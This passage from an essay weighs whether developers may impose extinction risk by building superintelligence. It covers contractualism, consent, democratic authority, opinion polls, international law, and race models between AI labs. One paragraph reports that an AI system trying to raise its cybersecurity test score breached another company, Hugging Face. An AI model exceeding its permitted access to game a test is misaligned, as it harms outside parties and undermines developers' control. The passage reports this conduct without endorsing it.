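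The adult who doesn't want the medicine resembles Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example from Rahul Kumar's "Risking and Wronging" (2015). Jeb wants nothing from modern life but lives under a flight path, where debris might fall on him. One reply is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from a society in which people can live by their own values, even if some of their choices create small risks for others. This reply works reasonably well for a one-in-a-million chance of falling debris, but poorly for a 10% chance of destroying both that society and Jeb's farm.

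Contractualists judge rules by what people in a given position generally have reason to want, so they could instead treat Jeb as an eccentric, though wanting an ordinary lifespan is hardly eccentric. People also differ in how much risk they will accept for the same reward, and Scharding (2021) argues in *Contractualism and risk preferences* that some people could reasonably reject the limits other contractualists propose.

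A seamstress in Dhaka who would love to live another 50 years but couldn't afford the medicine has the same expected years of life as Jeb. Her complaint is easier to meet, because somebody could give her the medicine. Neither has a strong objection to the slower launch, which takes about one expected year from each and gives the child 47 more.

### The dying patient's claim

The patient is the exception, because she would lose about 45 expected years by waiting. The child would lose only nine if the launch went ahead now rather than later. If contractualists simply side with the person who has the most to lose, they should side with the patient and support the launch. This is a problem for anyone who expected contractualism to support the Russian roulette objection.

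Frick accepts a similar result in a smaller case. Jones is trapped in a mine and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since no other miner has nearly as much at stake. But with 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that the theory then "goes too far" and needs to be supplemented by a principle that counts the total loss of life. Rüger objects that the theory is worth little if its defenders can drop it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

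Counting lives doesn't settle the question about AI either. In the table, waiting lowers the risk of extinction by seven percentage points, which saves 560 million of eight billion people on average. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the ten-year wait. Even if superintelligence could have saved them all, a launch now has only a 90% chance of succeeding, so it would save about 558 million on average, almost exactly as many as waiting would.

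A more important difference seems to be that rescuing Jones doesn't create the danger to the other miners, whereas a developer would create the danger to the child. A strong claim to be rescued doesn't include a claim on other people's lives. Scanlon notes, for example, that doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, but may not withhold it from the one so that they can use his organs to save the others.

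If a dying billionaire owned a machine with a 90% chance of curing him and a 10% chance of killing everyone, he would lose more by leaving it off than any other person would lose, on average, by his switching it on. A rule that only compared people one at a time would therefore let him switch it on, which almost nobody would accept. Contractualists can avoid this result by giving extra weight to the duty not to endanger others. They could also adopt partial aggregation, which lets many fairly serious harms outweigh a graver one but never lets any number of trivial harms do so. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) extends this view to cases of risk.

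Defenders of an early launch have a better reply: everyone will eventually be in the dying patient's position. Most people accept that ambulances may break traffic rules, although this endangers pedestrians, because anyone might need an ambulance one day. Similarly, the healthy child will grow old and want the cure. This is a good reason to build superintelligence at some point, but a much weaker reason to build it now, because the child will still be young in ten years.

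### Profits, payments and shared ownership

A founder whose shares would be worth billions runs the same risk of extinction as the seamstress but has far more to gain. Contractualists don't object to every inequality, and his fortune doesn't increase her danger. But his potential gain is a poor reason to impose the risk, since giving up a fortune is a much lighter burden than a serious chance of death. There would also be wealth to share, and if sharing it would be a small burden for the founder and a large help to the seamstress, she can reasonably reject any rule that lets him keep it all.

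She can also object to the unfairness itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that stays healthy as long as 90% of people keep off it. A rule that let only a privileged racial minority walk on the lawn would be objectionable even to someone who would rather nobody walked on it, because the rule disrespects everyone else. A plan that endangers all of humanity but reserves the wealth for a few seems open to a similar complaint.

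Kumar thinks flying is justifiable to Jeb if airlines take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Endörfer supposes that Jeb has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm to falling debris. Airlines could compensate people by promising $500,000 to each person they injure, or by giving everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing more. The two schemes have the same expected value, so Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist can't explain why 50 cents is too little. He calls this callous, and prefers the ex post view because it requires payment to the people who get hurt.

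Since extinction would leave nobody to compensate, any compensation would have to be paid in advance. At Endörfer's rate, even a 10% chance of losing an arm would cost $50,000 per person, or $400 trillion for eight billion people, which is more than three years of the world's output. Death is far worse than losing an arm, and Endörfer doesn't think money can compensate for it. He also denies that payment can justify every risk. For example, someone who loaded five chambers of a six-chamber revolver and fired at a stranger's legs would act wrongly even if he fully compensated the victim.

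Shared ownership is more promising. Russell values AGI at $15 quadrillion, which would come to nearly $1.9 million for each person alive if divided equally. A guaranteed share and access to the medicine would bring the seamstress's prospects much closer to the child's. Jeb would still gain nothing he wants. The shares would also pay out only if everyone survived, so they would make the gamble fairer but no safer. The seamstress, like the child, could still ask for a later launch at a lower risk.

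## Can the public consent, and who could decide for everyone?

A developer could convince people that the gamble is fair to each of them without asking for their consent. Medicine has the strictest rules about consent. If developers of superintelligence had a surgeon's duty to respect a competent adult's refusal, one such refusal anywhere in the world would stop them.

### Informed consent in medicine

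According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid if the patient understands what the doctors have disclosed, agrees voluntarily and has the mental capacity to decide. Consent covers only a particular act as described to the patient, so a man who consents to an examination for cancer has not consented to an experiment. The requirement gives one non-expert a veto over any number of experts. For example, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons even if every doctor in the hospital advises it.

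Philosophers disagree about why patients should have this veto. It protects them from careless or overconfident doctors, but it also lets them make choices that damage their health. Many bioethicists therefore appeal to autonomy, a person's control over their own life. This view has difficulty with a patient who refuses safe surgery because he has misunderstood the facts, when there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, so it isn't fully autonomous, but doctors still may not operate against his will. Apparently, a valid refusal requires less understanding than valid consent does. If the same is true of AI, people who know too little about superintelligence to give informed consent to building it can still refuse.

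The veto has an exception for refusals that put other people in severe danger. The dying patient from the last section might invoke it, since everyone who refuses the launch delays her cure. But the exception best fits cases like a contagious patient whose refusal would infect others, and a healthy person who refuses to bear a risk of extinction isn't making anyone ill.

Even medical researchers cannot get fully informed, specific consent from each participant when they study the health of whole populations (Sheehan, Thompson et al., 2019).

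### A veto for everyone or for no one

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, describes how people came to propose informed consent as a way to legitimise the risks of new technology. Hansson, who proposed the rule of fair exchange discussed earlier, argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't transfer from medicine to technology. Almost nobody could build a railway or a power station if everyone affected had a veto, but without a veto, some of those people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson refuses to call an arrangement without a veto informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

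If each of eight billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about e⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000. Some people who accept the Russian roulette objection would welcome the resulting ban, but a universal veto raises the paralysis problem again, because it would also forbid superintelligence at a one-in-a-trillion risk, along with most of the things people have ever built.

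Hansson had two other objections. The first, that engineers often can't identify who belongs to the affected group, hardly matters here because extinction would kill everyone. The second, that asking for consent presents the public with a finished proposal when people should also have a say in developing the alternatives, applies fully here. The healthy child in the last section would do best with a later and safer launch, but whoever wrote the ballot could get her permission for an immediate one by making no launch at all the only alternative.

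The philosopher Jukka Varelius tried to preserve collective consent without giving everyone an equal veto over every decision. He kept vetoes for some collective decisions, but thought that in the others each person's say should match their stake. For example, a landowner with no use for a field couldn't veto a project that other people needed to survive.

In the last section's example, this would give the dying patient five times as many votes as the child, because she stands to lose about 45 expected years by waiting and the child about nine by not waiting. At today's death rate, about eight people in 100 would die during a ten-year wait. If the other 92 were all in the child's position, waiting would win by 92 votes to 40. But these weights depend on the estimates of risk and benefit that people are arguing about, so whoever set the weights would more or less decide the question. Someone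 who thinks extinction is nearly impossible, or that the new medicine will never arrive, would weight the votes quite differently.

### Have people already agreed?

Häggström thinks the closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One method would be to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and nobody on Earth could opt out of the effects. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, compares three kinds of consent that might make such a project legitimate. Explicit consent requires people to actually say yes, so any one person could veto the project. The other two kinds don't require asking anyone.

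People give tacit, or implied, consent through their actions, so a developer might say that the public has accepted AI by using it. In the United States, about one in four adults uses a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but majorities also think AI is advancing too quickly. A student who asks a chatbot to check an essay has agreed, at most, to that product's terms, not to the company using her subscription fee to build something much more dangerous. People who have never used a chatbot would face the same danger.

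Actions can express consent only if people have a reasonable way to refuse. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country, comparing them to a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. People have even less of a way to refuse the risks of AI, because they would still be in danger if they stopped using chatbots.

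Wong also considers a more careful version, which infers consent from people's choices in similar situations. If people accept a certain risk of death from driving or from a dangerous job, perhaps they would accept the same risk from a new technology. This assumes that experts can measure the risks on a single scale, that people have the same values at work as elsewhere, and that those values don't change. Wong worries that this approach would let whoever knows the scale decide for everyone else. The approach also requires a comparable risk that people have already accepted. For extinction, the closest comparison is probably nuclear war, but governments also built nuclear weapons without asking the world's population.

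Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as when they understand the facts. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient after a car crash, since they can't ask and waiting could be fatal. A developer might similarly say that people would accept the gamble if they understood how much longer and better their lives could be.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that imaginary agreements bind anyone. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, nobody may take it on Wednesday and leave him $100. Wong adds that if people would agree to the gamble because it is good for them, then that benefit is what justifies it, and the imagined consent adds nothing. People also have incompatible ideas of a good life, so there is no single choice that "the informed person" would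 make. Jeb, for example, might understand every detail of the medicine and still prefer his farm.

An appeal to hypothetical consent is weakest when people have actually refused. Doctors may presume that an unconscious patient would consent to lifesaving treatment, but not after the patient wakes up and refuses it. The public, unlike an unconscious patient, can be asked, so a developer who thinks that informed people would agree could inform them and find out.

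### What a vote can and cannot do

Häggström gives up on informed consent and concludes that developers need democratic consent from the whole population. He thinks they would need it even without a catastrophe, because success would still transform society and cause havoc throughout the labour market. Such consent would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject well. He saw neither in August 2025. Data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the American midterm elections of 2026, but voting on where to build them is quite different from voting on whether to accept a risk of extinction.

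An ordinary election also shows little about whether the public consents to any one policy. *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011), a blog post, points out that even when "the people" are said to have chosen a policy, some of them chose a competing one, and that voters very rarely get to decide a single question. A referendum would let them do that, but some would still vote against the policy that won.

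People who lose a vote don't consent to the result, but they have reason to accept it if the procedure was fair, their basic rights are left alone and they can try again. Voters who dislike a tax, for example, can remove the government that imposed it at the next election. Extinction would leave no chance to try again, and would arguably violate people's basic rights too. A majority of the passengers in Häggström's taxi couldn't authorise the driver to jump the bridge with the others on board, at least if it would save only five minutes.

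So a vote could give a developer authority, but not everybody's permission. Wong describes the same shift in work on geoengineering research, where Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer first wanted informed consent and later replaced it with political legitimacy. A decision meets their later standard if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong argues that people's choice between these standards depends on what kind of democracy they favour. Those who want citizens to deliberate and decide directly will insist on explicit consent, while others will be satisfied with elected representatives. Both groups face the same difficulty with AI, because no existing institution represents everyone affected.

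### Who could authorise the risk?

A company has the weakest claim. It can gamble with its shareholders' money, and its staff can perhaps accept a danger for themselves, but neither has the authority to accept it for anyone else. Yet when a Fox News poll asked American voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Overseeing AI isn't the same as deciding whether to risk extinction, but the answers suggest that Americans have no obvious candidate in mind.

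A national government can claim to act for its citizens, who routinely have to bear risks that it approves, but it can't claim to act for people in other countries. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. French voters could not have settled the matter by approving the tests, because the fallout was landing on other people. (The court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, since France announced that it would stop them.) Similarly, even a unanimous American vote for superintelligence would leave out about 96% of the world's population.

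Governments routinely impose risks on foreigners, such as those from carbon emissions and nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against requiring foreign consent for every risk. It doesn't show that governments may impose the risk from advanced AI, since many people think the emissions and the weapons are also wrong because the foreigners they endanger haven't consented.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries with the leading developers, but only about a fifth of humanity. Including every government would formally cover nearly everyone, but many governments don't represent their people, and requiring them all to agree would give each one the veto that individuals can't have. A treaty that restricts superintelligence is much easier to justify than one that authorises it. Countries outside a restrictive treaty may lose some benefits, which matters a great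 deal to the dying patient, but the treaty doesn't expose anyone to a new danger.

A majority of the world's population would have the best claim to decide for everyone, but nobody has a way to hold such a vote. If the vote were held, slightly over four billion people could impose the gamble on slightly under four billion. The objectors would have a much weaker complaint than they have now if the majority were larger, the risk were low, and those who voted no were guaranteed a share of the benefits, but they still would not have agreed to the gamble.

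### Is it enough that no law forbids it?

Developers don't usually claim to have anyone's consent, and a defender could say they don't need it. In a free society, people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Nobody asked the public before building the internet, and inventors who had to win a vote first would invent very little. If the public thinks a technology is too dangerous, its elected legislature can ban it. On this view, Russell is wrong to object that developers lack permission, and only his charge that governments have neglected their duty remains.

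The argument is stronger when a government has heard the warnings and decided to go ahead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He has held this position even though some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. His administration also revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Elected officials made these decisions, so American democracy has not simply overlooked the subject.

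But an action can be legal and still be wrong. The companies that put lead in petrol broke no law for decades, which is a poor defence for the ones that knew lead was poisonous. Waiting for a legislature also works best when a product does limited harm first, so that lawmakers can see the damage and act, and they couldn't act after superintelligence had killed everyone. Relying on the law also leaves out people in other countries, as a national vote does. A farmer in Bolivia can't vote for the US Congress that declined to protect him.

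### Children and future people

About three in ten people alive today are under 18. In medicine, a parent or another proxy decides for a young child, but is supposed to choose what is good for the child. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation that their daughter needs, but they may not let someone play Russian roulette with her for a prize that would pay off the mortgage. If the child in the last section's example would do best by waiting, her parents can't properly vote for an immediate launch on her behalf, even if they would gain from it.

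People who don't yet exist can't give or refuse consent. Wong calls their consent an impossible requirement, and Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the idea has caused a great deal of confusion. In the debate over genetic changes that parents would pass on to their descendants, both sides have appealed to what future people would consent to. Gunderson concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict the technology. Similarly, AI developers can't claim the permission of future generations who would enjoy a wonderful world, any more than critics can claim their refusal.

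Someone could still represent the interests of future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. A similar office could examine plans for superintelligence. It would be more useful for deciding what kind of world to leave behind than for deciding whether to risk extinction, because judging that risk would require it to take a position on whether people who never exist lose anything.

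### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

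The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority would count as strong, or who would measure public support. One signatory, in *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, wants a global consensus, because otherwise everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. An American opinion poll would be far from enough to show such a consensus.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, thinks no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person. He supports the right kind of global ban until people know far better how to build superintelligence safely. But he hadn't signed the statement, mostly because of its condition about public support. He wanted to work out how much support a society should require for a technology that is otherwise safe, especially if the requirement goes beyond ordinary democratic decision-making.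 He said he might still sign.

Carlsmith has a point. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the first premise of the Russian roulette objection would be false, and the second condition would need some other basis. Häggström's remark about transforming society supplies one, although the internet also transformed society without a vote. A better basis is that "safe" never means zero risk. Scientists might agree that they had cut the chance of extinction to one in a thousand, which is still eight million expected deaths. They would know more than other people about the size of that risk, but they have no special authority to say whether it is worth taking.

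### What the polls show

In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Campaigners' polls deserve some suspicion, but independent ones show the same tendency.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI technology was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither.

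The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

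Question wording affects these results somewhat. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll that offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. In that poll, 63% said "too quickly", nearly the same share as in AP-NORC's, and only 19% called the pace about right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Opinion also shifts over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. The figure for liberals has since risen to 61%, while the figure for conservatives has hardly changed.

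None of this measures how many people refuse the gamble. A truck driver can think AI is developing too fast because they expect to lose their job. People can also be concerned about a risk and still accept it, as many do before surgery. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents harming it on their own. A poll about consent would have to state a risk and a benefit, such as a 5% chance that everyone dies and a good chance of living to 150, and offer waiting as an option.

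Even a perfect poll wouldn't amount to consent. A hospital can't operate on a woman without her consent just because 64% of similar patients said they would want the operation. The people polled only answered questions, and no one outside the sample has agreed to anything. But polls can be good evidence that consent is missing. A developer who claims that the public has tacitly accepted the race to superintelligence, or would accept it on reflection, has to explain why 77% of American adults want companies to slow down or stop. Those adults may be badly informed, but the case of the man who misunderstood his surgery shows that in medicine this isn't a reason to proceed without consent.

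### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must act against extinction risk from AI whether or not their voters ask them to. They start from the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures to prevent an activity from causing harm that could be serious and irreversible. The principle seems to apply to AI because extinction is irreversible and experts disagree about how likely it is.

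Druzin and colleagues connect the precautionary principle to the right to life in human rights law. This right forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from threats to life, including those from private companies. If precaution is a general principle of international law, as they maintain, states can't wait for proof that AI is lethal before protecting people from it. Present rules don't provide this protection. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, deal with other dangers and don't directly address extinction.

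If this is right, the lack of consent matters less than it seemed. People would have a claim to protection that their fellow citizens couldn't vote away, just as a majority can't vote to withdraw police protection from one street. The argument would also answer the view that developers may do anything the law doesn't forbid, since governments would be legally required to forbid such risky development.

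The step about precaution is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content, and American governments have long denied being bound by it. The main treaty protecting the right to life has gaps in the two countries that matter most. China signed it but never ratified it, and the United States has held that its duties under the treaty end at its borders, which would exclude the farmer in Bolivia. Precaution can also count against delay, because a ban might block new medicines that would have saved lives.

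A duty to regulate would also leave governments a lot of freedom. A state could require safety tests, set a limit on risk or ban superintelligence, and claim in each case that it had met the duty. No court could easily force the United States or China to do more. Each could also argue that restraining its own companies would protect nobody if the other country's companies carried on.

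## How does competition between developers raise the risk?

Companies make much the same argument about their rivals as governments do. Anthropic's plan for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

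The developer with the best model attracts customers, investors and researchers, and can spend the money on computing power for its next model. It also has more influence on governments that are deciding how to regulate AI. Taking precautions takes time, which reduces a developer's lead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions the company took last summer after one of its systems, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

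A careful developer bears the costs of its caution alone but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Suppose a month's delay lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. In expectation, this saves eight million lives, but only five of them are among the staff of a company with 5,000 employees. The delay may save nobody if a less careful rival uses the month to get ahead. Fear of that can push even a developer with no interest in money to hurry.

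### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

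A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams are competing, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at total safety, with an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Since a win is worth 1 point, this adds about 0.01 to its expected score. It also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.005 points on average by lowering its safety.

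The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until s = 0.5. A win is then worth only half a point, so a team that cut again would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

With n teams, the equilibrium is

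s = µ/(e × n),

or total safety if this comes to 1 or more. Five teams in the same position choose s = 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. Each of them expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous, while a cut in safety improves its chance of winning as much as before.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

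| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, the most capable team always wins, but it can't take all the precautions it would like. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and e = 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the team in second place could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.4, and would prefer a 40% chance of success to letting its rival win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2 so that nobody can overtake it. In general, the leader's safety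 level is its lead divided by e, so close races are the most dangerous.

More teams can lower the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. When µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a strong team is more likely to win when there are five.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also note that keeping capabilities secret could make trust harder to build. However, the model only covers knowledge of capabilities. A developer who learned that its rivals were taking good precautions might feel able to take more itself. The model excludes this possibility because the teams choose their safety levels without being able to make a deal.

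These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The highest figures also assume e = 1, which is odd if the disaster is extinction, because a team would then consider a rival's safe superintelligence as bad as the death of everyone on Earth, including its own staff. At a more sensible e = 0.1, up to ten teams that didn't know anyone's capability, including their own, would choose total safety if µ = 1. But if µ were also 0.1, so that cutting corners almost determined who won the race, even two teams would accept a 50% risk. Reducing hostility therefore helps only if cutting corners doesn't give a team too large an advantage.

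### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed. In an assurance game, by contrast, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does too. The usual example is two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

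Which game the developers are playing depends on how much they fear extinction. Suppose there are two developers, and extinction is worth 0 to both. If neither races, there is no risk and each gets 80. If only one races and all goes well, it gets 100 and the other gets 50. If both race and all goes well, each gets 70. The chance of extinction is the same whether one or both race, so in either case each developer's expected payoff is its payoff if all goes well multiplied by the chance of survival.

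If both developers put that chance of extinction at 10%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 80, 80 | 45, 90 |
| A races | 90, 45 | 63, 63 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B doesn't race, racing gets A 90 instead of 80, and if B does, it gets A 63 instead of 45. The same is true of B, so both race and get 63, although both could have had 80 if neither had raced.

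If they put the chance of extinction at 30%, the same situation becomes an assurance game.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 80, 80 | 35, 70 |
| A races | 70, 35 | 49, 49 |

If B restrains itself, A now does better by restraining itself too, because a 30% chance of dying outweighs the benefit of winning. A's better choice changes at a 20% risk, where racing alone is worth 80, the same as mutual restraint. This holds even if both developers care only about themselves, because extinction would kill the winner too.

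Mutual restraint is still not guaranteed, because A does better by racing if B races. With these payoffs, A should restrain itself only if it is more than 58% sure that B will too. If the chance of extinction were 60%, being 17% sure would be enough. Developers therefore need less trust in each other when they think the risk is higher, but only if they both think so. If A puts the risk at 30% and B at 10%, B will race whatever A does, and A will race in response.

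The tables also use the same risk whether one developer races or both do. If a second racer doubled a 30% risk, A would get 28 by racing and 35 by staying out, so it should restrain itself even if B raced. Many developers, however, believe that the danger would be greater without them.

Many people at the companies say they share the fear. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if this becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Pachocki later called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" once one understands the stakes (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He thinks OpenAI and its rivals may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently show that their systems are safe (TechRepublic's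 *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, 2026). In June, OpenAI had followed Anthropic in calling for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

Developers who ask for binding rules could be in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer 80 to 63. If a developer knew that its rivals were holding back and that nobody could punish it for racing, it would race in a prisoner's dilemma but hold back in an assurance game. Developers in an assurance game would therefore need a reliable way to check on one another more than they would need penalties.

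The best evidence would be what other companies do during a long, visible pause by one of them. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short for us to learn much from it. It does show that a developer will sometimes slow down without a deal, although OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to secure its systems after a break-in.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could launch a dangerous system even if none of them wanted to beat the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of people who can each take some step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, but each acts on their own judgement. If the step is a bad idea, it will still happen if just one of them wrongly thinks it is a good one. The group therefore acts more often than it should.

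Suppose ten developers could each launch an unsafe system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. One such mistake is enough for a launch, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one launch is about 65%. With two developers it would be 19%, and with five it would be 41%.

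Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction. The winner is whoever valued the item most, so they may have overpaid. Similarly, a developer that finds it alone considers a launch safe should suspect that it has missed something.

The 65% figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of at least one launch would be closer to 10%. Competition could raise the figure, because a company that badly wants to launch is more likely to believe a favourable test result. If each developer's chance of error rose to 20%, the chance of at least one launch would be 89%.

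Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If at least two of the ten developers had to judge the system safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 65% to 26%. If at least six had to agree, it would fall to about 1 in 6,800. But strict rules can also block safe systems. If all ten had to agree, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, they would block it 65% of the time.

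The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent. Its defense is plausible for much of science and business, where a bad product can be withdrawn and a good one may never get majority support in advance. It is less plausible for superintelligence, because extinction is irreversible, while developers who wrongly block a safe system can change their minds the following year.

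### How distrust created more developers

The number of developers matters in both the race model and the unilateralist's curse, and it has grown partly because people didn't trust the existing developers. DeepMind fits this pattern least well, because when Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, there was no comparable company to distrust. But Legg already considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

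Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried about a competitive race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

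In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Amodei has said it made more sense to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Each founder may have been right about the company they distrusted, but together they turned one developer into four. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly launching an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does so rises from 10% to 34%. A founder could answer that the new company is more careful than the old ones and will improve the whole industry. The race model can't test this, because it treats all teams as equally cautious by nature. But adding a careful developer doesn't remove the careless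 ones, so careful newcomers reduce the danger only if they persuade the others to slow down or take more care.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

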